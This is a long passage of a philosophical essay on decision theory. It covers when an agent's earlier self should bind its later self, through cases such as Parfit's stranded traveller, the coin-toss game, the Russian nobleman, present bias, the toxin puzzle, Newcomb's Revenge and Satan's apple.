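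The commitment may also come too late. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth and never revises her judgement. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) notes that in this version of Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory favours taking both boxes from any standpoint after the agent's birth. In the coin game, a causal agent would likewise see no point in binding himself as an adult, because he could no longer affect her judgement. An evidential agent might still bind himself before the toss, since doing so would be evidence that his DNA had led her to expect payment.

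In the most extreme case, the predictor tossed the coin before the agent was born, and the agent has known that it landed heads for as long as he has been able to think about it. He never gave tails a credence of one half, so he never had a reason to bind himself. DiGiovanni thinks the practical case for updateless reasoning fails here. He accepts that an agent's earlier self might do well to convince himself that such reasoning is correct, but he objects to extending this to facts the agent has always known, since there was never a version of the agent who didn't yet know whether he would exist.

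Some people would still pay, some of them because they care about the world where the coin landed tails or think that it exists too. Those people reject premise 1 or premise 2, and their reason doesn't easily carry over to cases that depend on a mathematical fact instead of a coin flip. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* finds it nonsensical to care for its own sake about a world in which a digit of π is different.

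Another reason is that the predictor may be simulating the agent to find out what he would do. If he is the simulation, paying $100 of simulated money earns the real agent $1,000. If his credence in being the simulation is s, and he cares about the real agent's money as his own, paying is worthwhile when

s × $1,000 is greater than (1 − s) × $100,

which is true when s is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A contributor to *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* suggests something similar for π. Checking a digit takes many steps, so an agent who is convinced that it is even may be deluded, while in reality it is odd and his willingness to pay earns the prize.

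The simulation argument has practical problems. A simulation that uses little computing power might be too crude to choose as the real agent would, or it might have different aims and not care whether the real agent gets the prize. The argument also requires the predictor, who is supposed to be honest, to tell the simulated agent that the coin landed heads when it landed tails. An agent who thinks he may be in a simulation is also not certain that the coin landed heads, so he has an ordinary reason to pay, which disappears if he becomes sure that he is real.

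In the discussion of Dai's post, a commenter argued for paying because about half of all such mathematical coins land each way, so agents who always pay do better over many games. That is a good reason for someone who expects other offers and thinks his choice now bears on them. Nesov replied that this argument changes the problem from one game into many. In his view, an agent who faces a single game and knows the digit should keep the money. He thought that an agent who sees a coin learns which of two possible worlds he is in, whereas an agent who learns a digit finds out that one of those worlds never existed. After further discussion with Dai, he became unsure about this and wrote that he no longer knew which decision was right.

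An agent who accepts premises 1 and 2, is sure of the fact, and has no other games to consider can still pay on principle, by doing what an ignorant earlier self would have wanted. If he never had such a self, he has to imagine one and decide what it would have known. In the comments on Nesov's first post, someone proposed a rival predictor who gives the prize to people who would refuse to pay. Suppose the imagined self sees a chance n of meeting this rival, whose prize is $1,000, and otherwise expects the usual game. A policy of paying is then worth $450 × (1 − n) and a policy of refusing $1,000 × n, so paying is better only if n is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. Defenders of paying reply that only one predictor has turned up and that the rival is speculation. But the agent had to learn who turned up, so they have to explain why the imagined self may know who is making the offer but not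 how the coin landed.

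## Do the earlier and later selves differ in values or in incentives?

People often try to bind their later selves because they expect to stop caring about what they care about now. Premise 3 excludes such cases. DiGiovanni thinks the traveller satisfies that premise, while Dai suspected that a wish like the traveller's must come from a mistake or from shifting values. To decide between them, we need to distinguish a change of values from a change of incentives, and we can start with people whose values plainly change.

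### The Russian nobleman

Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years and wants to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man asking as only his "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

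Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives a version of the nobleman case with dollar amounts. The nobleman is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now sending $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be free to give the other $50,000 to right-wing causes. If he makes both gifts, they cancel out.

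The young man most prefers a gift to the left only, then no gifts, then both gifts, and finally a gift to the right only. The older man ranks a gift to the right only first and a gift to the left only last, but he also prefers no gifts to both. Each therefore wants to make his own gift whatever the other does. If both do so, they give away the whole inheritance for nothing, and both would rather have kept it. Hedden points out that this is a prisoner's dilemma between two stages of one man's life.

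If the young man could bind his later self, he would sign the contract and forbid the later gift, the outcome the older man likes least. Both men would rather agree to make no gifts than waste the money, but the young man would not need to offer that agreement if he could impose his first choice.

### Present bias

A milder conflict comes from present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. Economists often model it by multiplying every delayed cost and benefit by a number β, which is below 1 for a present-biased person. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies and estimated β at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards.

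Suppose that on Monday a woman considers doing a tedious job on Tuesday. It will cost her 10 units of effort that day and bring her a benefit of 12 on Wednesday. If β is 0.75 and she doesn't otherwise discount the future, the plan is worth

0.75 × 12 − 0.75 × 10 = 1.5

to her on Monday, so she wants to do the job. By Tuesday the effort is no longer in the future, and the job is worth

0.75 × 12 − 10 = −1,

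so she puts it off, although she has learned nothing new. If β were 0.938, the job would still be worth about 1.3 to her on Tuesday, and she would do it.

She follows the same rule on both days, which is to give more weight to the present. But "the present" means Monday on Monday and Tuesday on Tuesday, so she prefers different things on each day. Her values are indexical, meaning that they refer to "me", "now" or "this world", and what she prefers depends on who, when or where she is.

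People who foresee such reversals may want to bind themselves even if nobody rewards them for it. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested this with a rural bank in the Philippines in 2003 and 2004 (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*). They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered a new savings account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Clients who opened one could not withdraw their money, except in an emergency, until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so someone who trusted her later self to leave the money alone had little to gain from the restriction. Even so, 202 of the 710 (28.4 per cent) opened one.

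The survey had asked people to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. About 27.5 per cent were more patient about the distant choice than about the near one, as present bias predicts. Women who answered this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account, though this estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level. For men the difference was small and could easily have been due to chance. About a fifth of people were less patient about the distant choice. This pattern may be mostly noise, and it did not predict who opened an account.

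After a year, clients assigned to get the offer had added 411 pesos (about $8) more to their savings than clients the bank had left alone, a difference of about 81 per cent of their starting savings. The bank's marketers also visited a third group and encouraged them to save, but did not offer them the account. This group's savings grew less on average than the offer group's, but the difference was not statistically significant. After two and a half years, the offer group's gain over the clients left alone had shrunk to 33 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

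Ashraf and colleagues also consider whether some women used the account to keep money from their families, in which case they were not trying to restrain their later selves. Other studies give more reason for caution about what we can infer from a wish to be bound. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered people contracts to go to the gym more often and contracts to go less often. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Accepting a contract was only weakly related to measured time inconsistency, and making people more aware of their own inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. In the *When Commitment Fails* experiment, people on low incomes chose their own savings plans and the penalties for abandoning them. Of those who signed up, 55 per cent defaulted and lost money.

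### Two questions

A complete history is a full account of everything that happens, with nothing left uncertain. Two questions help to tell a change of values from a change of incentives:

1. Do the earlier and later selves rank complete histories alike?
2. Would the earlier self choose as the later one does if it had the same information and the prediction were already made?

If the answer to both is yes, the selves differ only in their incentives. If either answer is no, they differ in their values.

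We have to compare how the selves rank histories because people with constant values often change their minds about acts. Suppose the Russian turned against giving away his land only because he learned that it would cause a famine. He would always have preferred histories in which the peasants had enough to eat to those in which they starved, and at age 20 he would have chosen to keep the land if he had known about the famine. His younger self should then want his older self to decide. In Hedden's story, by contrast, we can suppose that no fact would have persuaded the young man to keep the land.

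Two selves can rank histories the same way and still disagree about risk. Both may prefer $100 to $50 and $50 to nothing, but the earlier self might give up a certain $50 for a 60 per cent chance of $100 while the later self would not. We can detect this difference by asking what the earlier self would choose if he had the later self's information. The question must assume that the prediction has already been made, because otherwise the earlier self would also consider how his choice might affect it.

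The traveller's earlier and later selves both prefer being rescued and keeping the money to being rescued and paying, and both prefer either outcome to being left behind. They differ only in which outcomes are still possible. In the desert, with a driver who can reliably tell whether he will pay, he will be rescued and pay if he plans to pay, and be left behind if he plans to refuse. At the cash machine, he has already been rescued and can choose whether to pay. The same ranking therefore favours planning to pay in the desert and refusing in town. The earlier self would also refuse if he knew that he was already in town and that the driver had made her decision.

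The player in the coin game also passes the test. Before and after the toss, he prefers winning $1,000 on tails to keeping his $100 on heads, and prefers keeping the $100 to handing it over. His earlier self would also keep the money if he knew that the coin had landed heads.

Dai describes a harder case in the comments on his post *Where do selfish values come from?*. A machine is about to copy an egoist. One of the two copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for himself and 2 units for the other copy. Beforehand, the egoist sees both copies as his future. If he adds up their pleasure, he prefers a total of 2 to a total of 1. If he thinks instead that he has an even chance of becoming either copy, a chooser who keeps the pleasure is worth

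0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

to him, and a chooser who gives it away is worth

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Either way, he wants the chooser to give the 1 unit away. But the chooser is also an egoist and now cares only about his own pleasure, so he takes it.

This can happen even if the egoist has no uncertainty about the world. Suppose he knows beforehand that the copy in the red room will choose. The chooser later learns only "I am the one in the red room". The egoist prefers the history in which the red-room copy gives the pleasure away, and the red-room copy prefers the one in which he keeps it. Learning more facts about the rooms or the people in them would not make the two agree.

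| Case | Same ranking of complete histories? | Same choice, given the later self's information and a prediction already made? | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian nobleman | No | No | Values |
| Present-biased woman | No | No | Values, because "now" has moved |
| Traveller | Yes | Yes | Incentives |
| Player in the coin game | Yes | Yes | Incentives |
| Copied egoist | No, unless the histories say which copy is "me" | No, unless he can learn beforehand which copy he will be | Values, because "me" has narrowed |

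The nobleman, the woman and the egoist face no predictor, so for them only the later self's information matters. The test doesn't apply to an agent who follows updateless decision theory, because that agent would pay at both times.

### An agent whose concern narrows

The table supports DiGiovanni, but Dai's post suggests another way to describe the player in the coin game. Dai asks how an agent could come to care about itself more than about others. It might value only its own perceptions, or it might have fixed values that include a detailed description of itself, although humans are not born with such a description. Or its values might change as it learns. Such an agent starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation, until it cares only about itself.

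Suppose both results of the coin toss really happen, in separate worlds, to two versions of such an agent. Before the toss, the agent cares about both versions. Paying costs one of them $100 and brings the other $1,000, for a total gain of $900. After seeing heads, the agent no longer cares about the version that saw tails, so paying is just a loss of $100 and it refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore have wanted to bind itself to pay.

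These calculations are the same as the ordinary player's, with amounts of concern in place of probabilities, so we could not tell the two apart by watching them play. If the agent gives each version half of its concern, it also gains $450. The two still match when the evidence is unreliable. If some versions glimpse heads when the coin has landed tails, an agent that glimpses heads still cares about those versions, just as the ordinary player keeps some credence in tails.

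This is a serious case for the values reading. It explains why an agent would want to overrule a better-informed later self, which had puzzled Dai, and the explanation is the same as for the nobleman. It also explains why the agent would want to change itself. Dai says that an agent whose concern narrows is not reflectively consistent, meaning that by its own standards it should change how it makes decisions. He says the same of an agent that values only its own perceptions. Both would refuse to pay in the coin game. A commenter doubted that refusing was a fault, since the game doesn't seem to have a right answer. Dai replied with the example of the copied egoist, who has a clear reason to change himself before the copying begins.

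The egoist could do this by freezing his values. If he cares equally about both copies now and makes that concern permanent, whichever copy gets the choice will give the pleasure away. Dai thinks that an AI whose values were narrowing would freeze them as they stood. A human might instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and try to rewind his values, but if he rewound them to before his first observation, he would no longer be selfish at all. Dai does not know whether we should freeze our selfish values, rewind them or leave them alone.

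Another commenter suggested that an agent can value itself without a detailed description of itself, because it can point to itself. He compared this to a file position stored in a computer's memory, which picks out different data on another machine. The egoist's problem arises in the same way, because both copies inherit the instruction to look after "me", but "me" refers to a different person for each copy.

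But selfishness cannot explain why people want to bind themselves in the coin game. An altruist who cares equally about everyone would want the chooser to give the pleasure away both before and after the copying, so she would not need to bind herself. Yet she would still want to bind herself before the coin toss if she planned to give all her winnings to famine relief. To explain this as a change of values, we would have to say that she cares only about people in "this world", and that the meaning of this phrase narrows when she sees the coin. Dai allows that someone could care about others in this way, but he finds it counterintuitive.

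The values reading is even harder to apply when the game depends on a digit of π, which is the same in every possible world. We would have to say that the player first cared about people in an impossible world and then stopped. It is much simpler to say that he did not know the digit and then learned it.

### Christiano's bell

Paul Christiano, who works on aligning AI with human interests, makes a broader case that the selves differ in values in an essay on decision theory. He starts with a creature whose goals change every midnight. It wants to create beauty on Monday and joy on Tuesday. On Monday it would like to stop the change, but on Tuesday it has no special reason to return to Monday's projects.

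Christiano thinks that people change in a similar way when they learn things. Suppose that at 7am he thinks there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at 8am. He doesn't mind whether the version of him who hears the bell or the version who hears silence stubs his toe. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he would much rather it were the version who heard silence.

The obvious reply is that only his beliefs have changed, not his preferences. Christiano answers with a second story, in which a machine copies him at seven and sends the copies to two cities, only one of which will hear the bell. Before the copying, he knows everything that will happen and cares about both copies. After the bell rings, the copy who hears it cares mostly about himself. The two stories would feel much the same to him, so he sees no reason to describe only one of them as a change of preferences.

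Christiano doubts that there is any fact about which copy is really him, so he is unpersuaded by the claim that he cared about "me" all along and just didn't know which copy he would become. But he also writes that "it all amounts to the same thing" whether his preferences change or they stay fixed on something like "the real me" and the meaning of that phrase changes.

Christiano uses this to explain why people disagree about Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In his version, a person sees that the big box is empty and has to decide whether to take the small one. Beforehand, she cared about each possible outcome for her in proportion to its probability. When she sees the empty box, she stops caring about the versions of herself who see a full one, so she takes the small box. If she still cared about them, she might leave it. Christiano thinks most of what people call updateless behaviour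 comes from preferences that stay constant in this way, but he doesn't think rationality requires such preferences. He says his own altruistic preferences are roughly constant, partly because he is unsure which world is the real one, but his selfish preferences are not.

A reader of the essay objected that the comparison with the changing creature is inexact. If the person who sees an empty box leaves the small one, people who see full boxes become more likely to exist, but none of them gets any more money. Likewise, the traveller's readiness to pay makes it less likely that the driver will leave him behind, but it does not help him if the driver already has. On Monday, by contrast, the creature wants its later self to carry on with a particular project.

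### How much of the dispute is verbal

Christiano is right that the copying case can be described in more than one way. If there is a fact about which copy the egoist will become, he could learn it beforehand, and his case would be like the coin game. He would rank "I get 2" above "I get 1" at both times, and if he knew he would be the chooser, he would want the chooser to keep the pleasure. If there is no such fact, he has nothing to be uncertain about, and it is more natural to say that his concern has narrowed.

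The coin game likewise depends on premise 1, that there is one real world. If both results of the toss happen somewhere, "the real world" means only "the world I am in", and the player who sees heads is like a copy who finds himself in the red room. If only one result happens, there was never a second player for him to stop caring about. Dai and Christiano take the possibility of many real worlds seriously and DiGiovanni does not, so their disagreement is about more than the word "values". But on either view, an agent should want to bind itself before the toss.

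For someone who accepts premises 1 and 2, the incentives reading is better. It explains the cases of the driver, the coin and the digit of π without supposing that the agent ever cared about anything unreal. It also fits the way the agent's concerns respond to evidence. Suppose the traveller at the cash machine begins to suspect that he is delirious and still in the desert, with the driver studying his face. He will immediately want to be someone who pays, though his values haven't changed. The middle-aged nobleman's values have changed, so he would not become a socialist again if he learned that he was only 45.

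### Wronged, mistaken or outvoted

The choice of reading also affects how we judge what the earlier self does to the later one. The nobleman's later self has the strongest complaint, because someone who despises his aims has disposed of his money. Parfit is more sympathetic to the young man. He says most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to him. If a smoker made a friend promise to withhold cigarettes and then begged for them, addiction would cloud his judgement, but the middle-aged nobleman's judgement is clear. Even so, his wife may feel that he cannot release her from her promise, because the man she made it to in a sense no longer exists.

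Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this argument undermines the young man's own position. Parfit's account suggests that nobody can bind another person by his promise. If the older man is a different self, the young one has tried to sign away an inheritance that belongs to somebody else. If the older man has instead kept many of his memories, traits and projects, he has also kept some right to release his wife from her promise. Beck adds that she may also have changed over the twenty years, in which case her promise may no longer bind her.

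The traveller's later self has much less reason to object to the binding. If the driver never errs, he would not be in town without it, so he is better off by his own ranking. If she sometimes errs, he may wonder whether he would have got the lift anyway, but he would have taken the same gamble in the desert.

In the coin game, the player who sees heads is better described as outvoted. He loses $100 and gets nothing for it. But before the toss, his earlier self gave his interests the same weight as those of the player who would see tails, and that player had ten times as much at stake. The young nobleman, by contrast, gave his later self's politics no weight.

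These later selves need not be making a mistake. On Hedden's time-slice view, the nobleman can waste his inheritance without being irrational at either age, because no single self chooses both of the gifts that cancel out. Two rational prisoners can both defect for the same reason. A researcher who replied to another of Dai's posts takes the stricter view that it is irrational not to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and she compares the copies' conflicts to those between the selves of a present-biased person. But even if she is right, the mistake could be the egoist's failure to bind himself, rather than the chooser's decision to take the pleasure once he is free to.

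Present bias is harder to judge. The woman who puts off her job on Tuesday may regret it on Wednesday, so most of her selves might oppose the delay. In the Philippine experiment, 110 of the accounts with a target date matured within the year, and clients chose to leave their money in 109 of them. This suggests that the restriction had not frustrated many of their later selves. However, half of all the accounts held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, so some clients had little to withdraw.

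The copied egoist can fix only the chooser's act, so that the chooser gives up the pleasure and resents it, or he can fix the chooser's concern for the other copy, so that the chooser doesn't object. One reader of Christiano's essay thought that if we see our future selves as distinct agents, fixing their values looks a lot like brainwashing. Christiano agreed that we should usually respect our successors' values, but he thought it clearly right to prevent the change in cases like the transparent boxes, because one's present values are a reasonable compromise among the people one might become. Another reader replied that much of the benefit comes from one-way transfers, which help some of these people and harm others. Dai's chooser is among those harmed, because he gives up a unit of pleasure and gets nothing back.

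## Ways of binding a later self and what they cost

The egoist who is about to be copied can fix what the chooser will do or change what the chooser cares about. The traveller in the desert could use either method, or others. These methods differ in what they leave his later self to decide at the cash machine, and in how much they harm him if things do not go as he expected.

### An extra option or a stronger will

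Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, separates two abilities that people call binding. The first is having an extra option that settles a later act now. If the traveller can radio his bank from the desert and order it to pay the driver when he arrives, he has no later decision to make about paying. The second is unusual willpower, which means the agent always does what it planned. A traveller with this ability has no extra option in the desert. He decides there to pay, and at the cash machine he pays because that was his plan, even though nothing stops him from walking away.

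Meacham argues that only the extra option helps someone who follows standard decision theory at every step. Such a person will radio the bank, because that is his best act in the desert. Willpower doesn't help him, because under the theory his best act at the machine is to walk away. He doesn't need willpower to do that, and if he carries out a plan to pay, he has stopped following the theory. Meacham admits that the distinction between willpower and the extra option is not sharp. A strong-willed man could also be described as having the extra option, since his decision in the desert leads directly to payment.

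In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a bound later self as an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. He holds that nobody can rationally decide to take one box in Newcomb's problem, though a rational agent who bound himself early enough may end up taking one.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) gives a reason to doubt that the traveller can bind himself just by making up his mind. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check whether you intend to drink it. The money will reach your account hours before you are due to drink, and you are then free to change your mind.

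You would happily be ill for a day in return for $1 million. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You can see this tonight, so you expect not to drink it, and someone who expects to change his mind does not really have the intention. Gritting your teeth and repeating that you will drink it doesn't help. Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on one's reasons for acting. People therefore cannot intend something merely because having the intention would benefit them, and the same is true of beliefs.

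Spohn (2012) argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that you can win the money. In his view, someone who has really decided refuses even to entertain the thought of reconsidering. If you decide this way before midnight, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and your drinking the next day. Your choice is then between getting both the money and a day's illness, or getting neither, so you should decide to drink.

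Spohn points out that people often go to bed with a plan and carry it out in the morning, or settle on a holiday months ahead. These examples support him only weakly, because people usually still want to go when the holiday comes, whereas the toxin drinker wakes up with the money already in his account and a vial that can only hurt him. Spohn makes a good case that an agent who could refuse to reconsider would get the money, but he does not explain how someone without this ability could acquire it.

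DiGiovanni warns that a resolution does not bind one's later self. An agent who wrongly believes it has committed itself may end up worse off. For example, a traveller who trusts his own resolve will not bother to radio the bank.

### What the later self finds at the cash machine

In Kavka's story, your son suggests giving yourself a separate reason to drink. You could promise to drink to someone who would never release you from the promise, sign away your whole fortune to your least favourite political party if you fail to drink, or hire a hitman to kill you in that case. These arrangements would work, so the billionaire's contract forbids them all.

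The traveller has no such contract. Suppose he agrees to give a friend a sum F if he does not pay the driver. At the machine he can pay and keep $999,000, or refuse and keep $1,000,000 − F, so he will pay if F is more than $1,000. If the friend would collect only half the time, F must be more than $2,000. His later self still freely chooses the option that is best for him.

The penalty costs him nothing if he pays the driver, but he may be unable to. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the machine is broken and the driver leaves without her fare, a $50,000 penalty costs him $500 on average, and a $3,000 penalty only $30. He also needs a friend who will not take pity on him, as the Russian nobleman needed a wife who would hold him to his word.

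The bank order leaves the later self no choice. It involves no penalty and needs no stern friend, but it is rigid. Unless the traveller thought to add a condition, the bank will pay the driver even if she drops him twenty miles short of town. Meacham allows for partial binding, which fixes what the agent does in one kind of situation and leaves the agent free to choose in others. Partial binding usually gives up less, but the traveller can include only the conditions he thinks of.

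A conscience works like a penalty that nobody else has to enforce. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) models which tastes would help people in markets where they need to bind themselves to acts that will later look unattractive. These tastes turn out to be very different from those economists usually assume. He observes that a blush may embarrass people by revealing a lie, but being known to blush gives them a great advantage where others have to trust them.

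Parfit's stranded motorist had a face that showed his intentions but no conscience to make him pay, so the driver could see that he would not. A man with a conscience and an unreadable face would have paid, but the driver would have had no reason to believe him. If the motorist would rather lose $1,000 than feel the guilt of cheating her, and his face shows it, she will take him to town, where he will still have a choice and will choose to pay.

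A traveller who has always had a conscience has no need to bind himself, since his earlier and later selves would both rather pay than feel guilty. If he develops one in order to be trusted, he changes his values on purpose. Premise 3 then fails, but the change is his means of binding himself rather than the danger he is guarding against. Developing a conscience also takes longer than a driver would wait. And he cannot switch it off afterwards, so he will also pay drivers who would have taken anyone.

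An agent might instead replace its decision rule. Its later self then makes a real choice, but by a standard that its earlier self selected. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask which agents would leave their decision procedure alone if they could rewrite it, a question that matters for AI systems that can change their own code. A causal decision theorist who expected to face Newcomb's problem would rewrite it. An updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once would leave it alone, provided that its success depends only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. This is because for every policy that involves rewriting itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting, and so does equally well. An updateless agent that chooses one action at a time can settle on a worse policy. Suppose that it must press a red or a green button on two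 occasions, and that someone wipes its memory in between. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for one of each. If it is more than two-thirds sure that it presses red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one, and may end up with $5. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent would also leave its procedure alone, but they have to assume that it never settles on a worse policy in this way. Their most realistic proof lets each rewriting change only a single response, and requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is.

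### Satan's Apple

So far, the agents who gain by binding themselves have faced a predictor, expected to learn something or feared a change in their own values. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a case with none of these features. Satan cuts an apple in half, then halves what remains, and so on without end. He offers Eve the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, offering them all within two minutes. She may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden.

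Meacham supplies figures. Eve values each piece at its size, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4 and the nth 1/2ⁿ. Expulsion is worth −10. She believes that what she does about one piece will not affect what she does about the others. If she is going to take only finitely many of the others, she can take this one too without being expelled. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, refusing this one will not save her. Either way she gains 1/2ⁿ by taking it. The same is true of every piece, so she takes them all and gets

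(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) − 10 = 1 − 10 = −9.

She could have had 0 by refusing every piece. If she can bind herself at the start to take only the first k pieces, she gets 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is about 0.999 for ten pieces. No value of k is best, because one more piece is always a slight improvement, but any of them is far better than −9. A plan that she can revise doesn't help her, because if she plans to stop after a million pieces, she will then have as good a reason to take the next one as she had for all the others.

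The trouble comes from the infinite number of pieces. If God expelled Eve for taking more than a hundred, she would stop there, because the next piece would get her expelled. In Satan's version, no single piece determines whether she is expelled. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares her situation to that of someone with circular preferences, who would pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, though none of Eve's preferences is obviously faulty.

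Arntzenius and colleagues imagine replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles. Each adviser decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others, so he recommends taking piece 37. An evidential decision theorist in his cubicle might refuse the piece, because if the advisers are alike, his refusal is a sign that the rest are refusing too. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, reject this reasoning.

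Eve's binding also has to be extremely strong. Suppose she binds herself to refuse everything, but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of slipping at each offer. She has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through the first million offers without a slip. But over infinitely many offers, she is certain to slip infinitely often, and so to lose Eden. Nobody will face such a series of offers, so the case has little practical importance. It does show that an agent can want to bind itself without being worried about a predictor, a piece of news or a change of heart.

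### Committing in advance to a general rule

The bank order, the friend's penalty and Eve's plan all require the agent to know in advance what situation he will face. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent hears about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. He could still have bound himself in time by adopting a general rule that happened to cover the case.

Spohn suggests that a rational agent may have committed himself to taking one box without noticing, and may discover this only when he starts to deliberate in front of the boxes. The predictor has already inferred the commitment from his consistent behaviour. Spohn compares this with a desire to smoke. If a gene caused both the desire and lung cancer, and smoking itself did no harm, someone with the desire might as well smoke. But if the desire itself caused the cancer, she would be better off without it. Similarly,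 he thinks, a commitment to take one box causes the predictor to fill it, so a causal decision theorist has reason to be committed.

He grants that it sounds strange to be committed to something one has never considered, and that this may be the weak part of his account. In its defence, he says that most people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the question. But that belief is stable because it agrees with everything else they know, whereas the commitment to take one box has to hold even when the agent sees another $1,000 that it could simply pick up.

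In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied proposes that people adopt such a rule deliberately. They make what he calls the "great commitment", resolving to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. He regards it as a tautology that making this commitment is good. People who make it will act as functional decision theory recommends, but they need not believe that each act is rational. A traveller who has made it stands at the cash machine wishing he could keep his $1,000, but can't bring himself to leave without paying. Schmied calls this a kind of loyalty to one's past self, and compares it to telling oneself at night to get up early. In reply to a reader, he suggests that making the commitment may be as easy as flipping a switch. He also says he deliberately left its content vague so that nobody has to worry about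 having committed to something crazy.

The toxin puzzle makes it hard to believe that anyone can make the switch at will. If you could, you could do it at five to midnight and collect your million. The vagueness is also a drawback, because a driver who wants to know whether she will get her fare learns less from a traveller who has yet to work out what he is committed to than from one who has ordered his bank to pay her.

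Schwarz raises a different objection, which applies even to commitments that hold. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the agent again chooses between taking only an opaque box and also taking a clear box that holds $1,000. But this predictor has predicted what the agent would do in Newcomb's original problem. If the agent would take one box there, she has left the opaque box empty, and if the agent would take both, she has put $1 million in it. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since taking only one would not change what she put in. If both predictors are perfect, the results are as follows.

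| What the agent would do in Newcomb's problem | Gets in Newcomb's problem | Gets in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

A commenter asked why an agent could not bind himself to take one box in the original problem and both in the other. Schwarz replied that the one-boxer in his example already does this and still gets only $1,000.

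Let n be the probability that an agent who will meet one of these problems meets the original. Being committed to take one box is then better if

n × $999,000 is greater than (1 − n) × $1,000,000,

which is true when n is above about 0.50025. The commitment therefore pays if the original problem is even slightly more common than its reverse.

Another commenter argued that situations that reward trustworthiness are far more common. People constantly judge others' characters when deciding whether to trust them with money or power, whereas only a demon would reward people for being untrustworthy. Schwarz answered that real people care not only about money but also about the other person, their own integrity and reputation, and doing the right thing. If he is right, many of them would keep their word in these everyday cases anyway, and a general commitment would add little.

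The commenter's argument is strong for cases like the driver's. If her costs are $500, she makes $500 on every traveller who pays, so she has good reason to look for them. Hardly anyone gains by rewarding people who would have cheated the driver. A gang might want a recruit who will break his promises to the police, but we can expect such cases to be less common than ordinary trust. Newcomb's original predictor, however, gains nothing by filling the box, so we have no more reason to expect her than to expect the vengeful one, as Schwarz says. The rarity of revenge is therefore a reason to commit to keeping bargains with people who benefit from them, but it does little to support taking one box.

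Schmied could accept all this. If Newcomb's Revenge were more common than the original Newcomb's Problem, it would have been good to commit to taking both boxes in the original, so the great commitment would require that. Schwarz's objection does not refute a rule this flexible, but people cannot tell what the rule requires without knowing which predictors they are likely to meet.

### Fixing too much too early

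An agent that binds itself to a specific act can't use anything it later learns to choose a different one. The woman crossing the bay would gain nothing in return for this loss, because nobody is trying to predict her.

An agent that does face a predictor has to decide which information its later act should depend on. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of the coin game in which the agent pays $10 on heads and the prize on tails is $100. The coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent watches some trial tosses before the real one. Suppose that there are twenty trial tosses and that they all land heads. The chance of heads on the real toss is then 21/22, so being ready to pay is worth

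1/22 × $100 − 21/22 × $10 = −$5.

Whether the agent should make an exception for twenty heads in the trial tosses depends on how the predictor decides whom to reward. If she considers only what the agent would have done after the trial tosses it actually saw, it should bind itself to pay except after twenty heads. Such a run comes up one time in 21, so the exception is worth about 24 cents on average. If she instead awards the prize with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, counting all the trial results it might have seen, the same exception reduces its chance of the prize whatever the trial tosses show, and costs it about $1.93 on average. An agent that binds itself before it knows which method she uses may make the wrong choice about the exception.

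The agent can't solve the problem by learning everything first and then choosing what to ignore, because that choice would depend on what it had learned. A predictor who foresaw this would treat the agent as one that uses the information.

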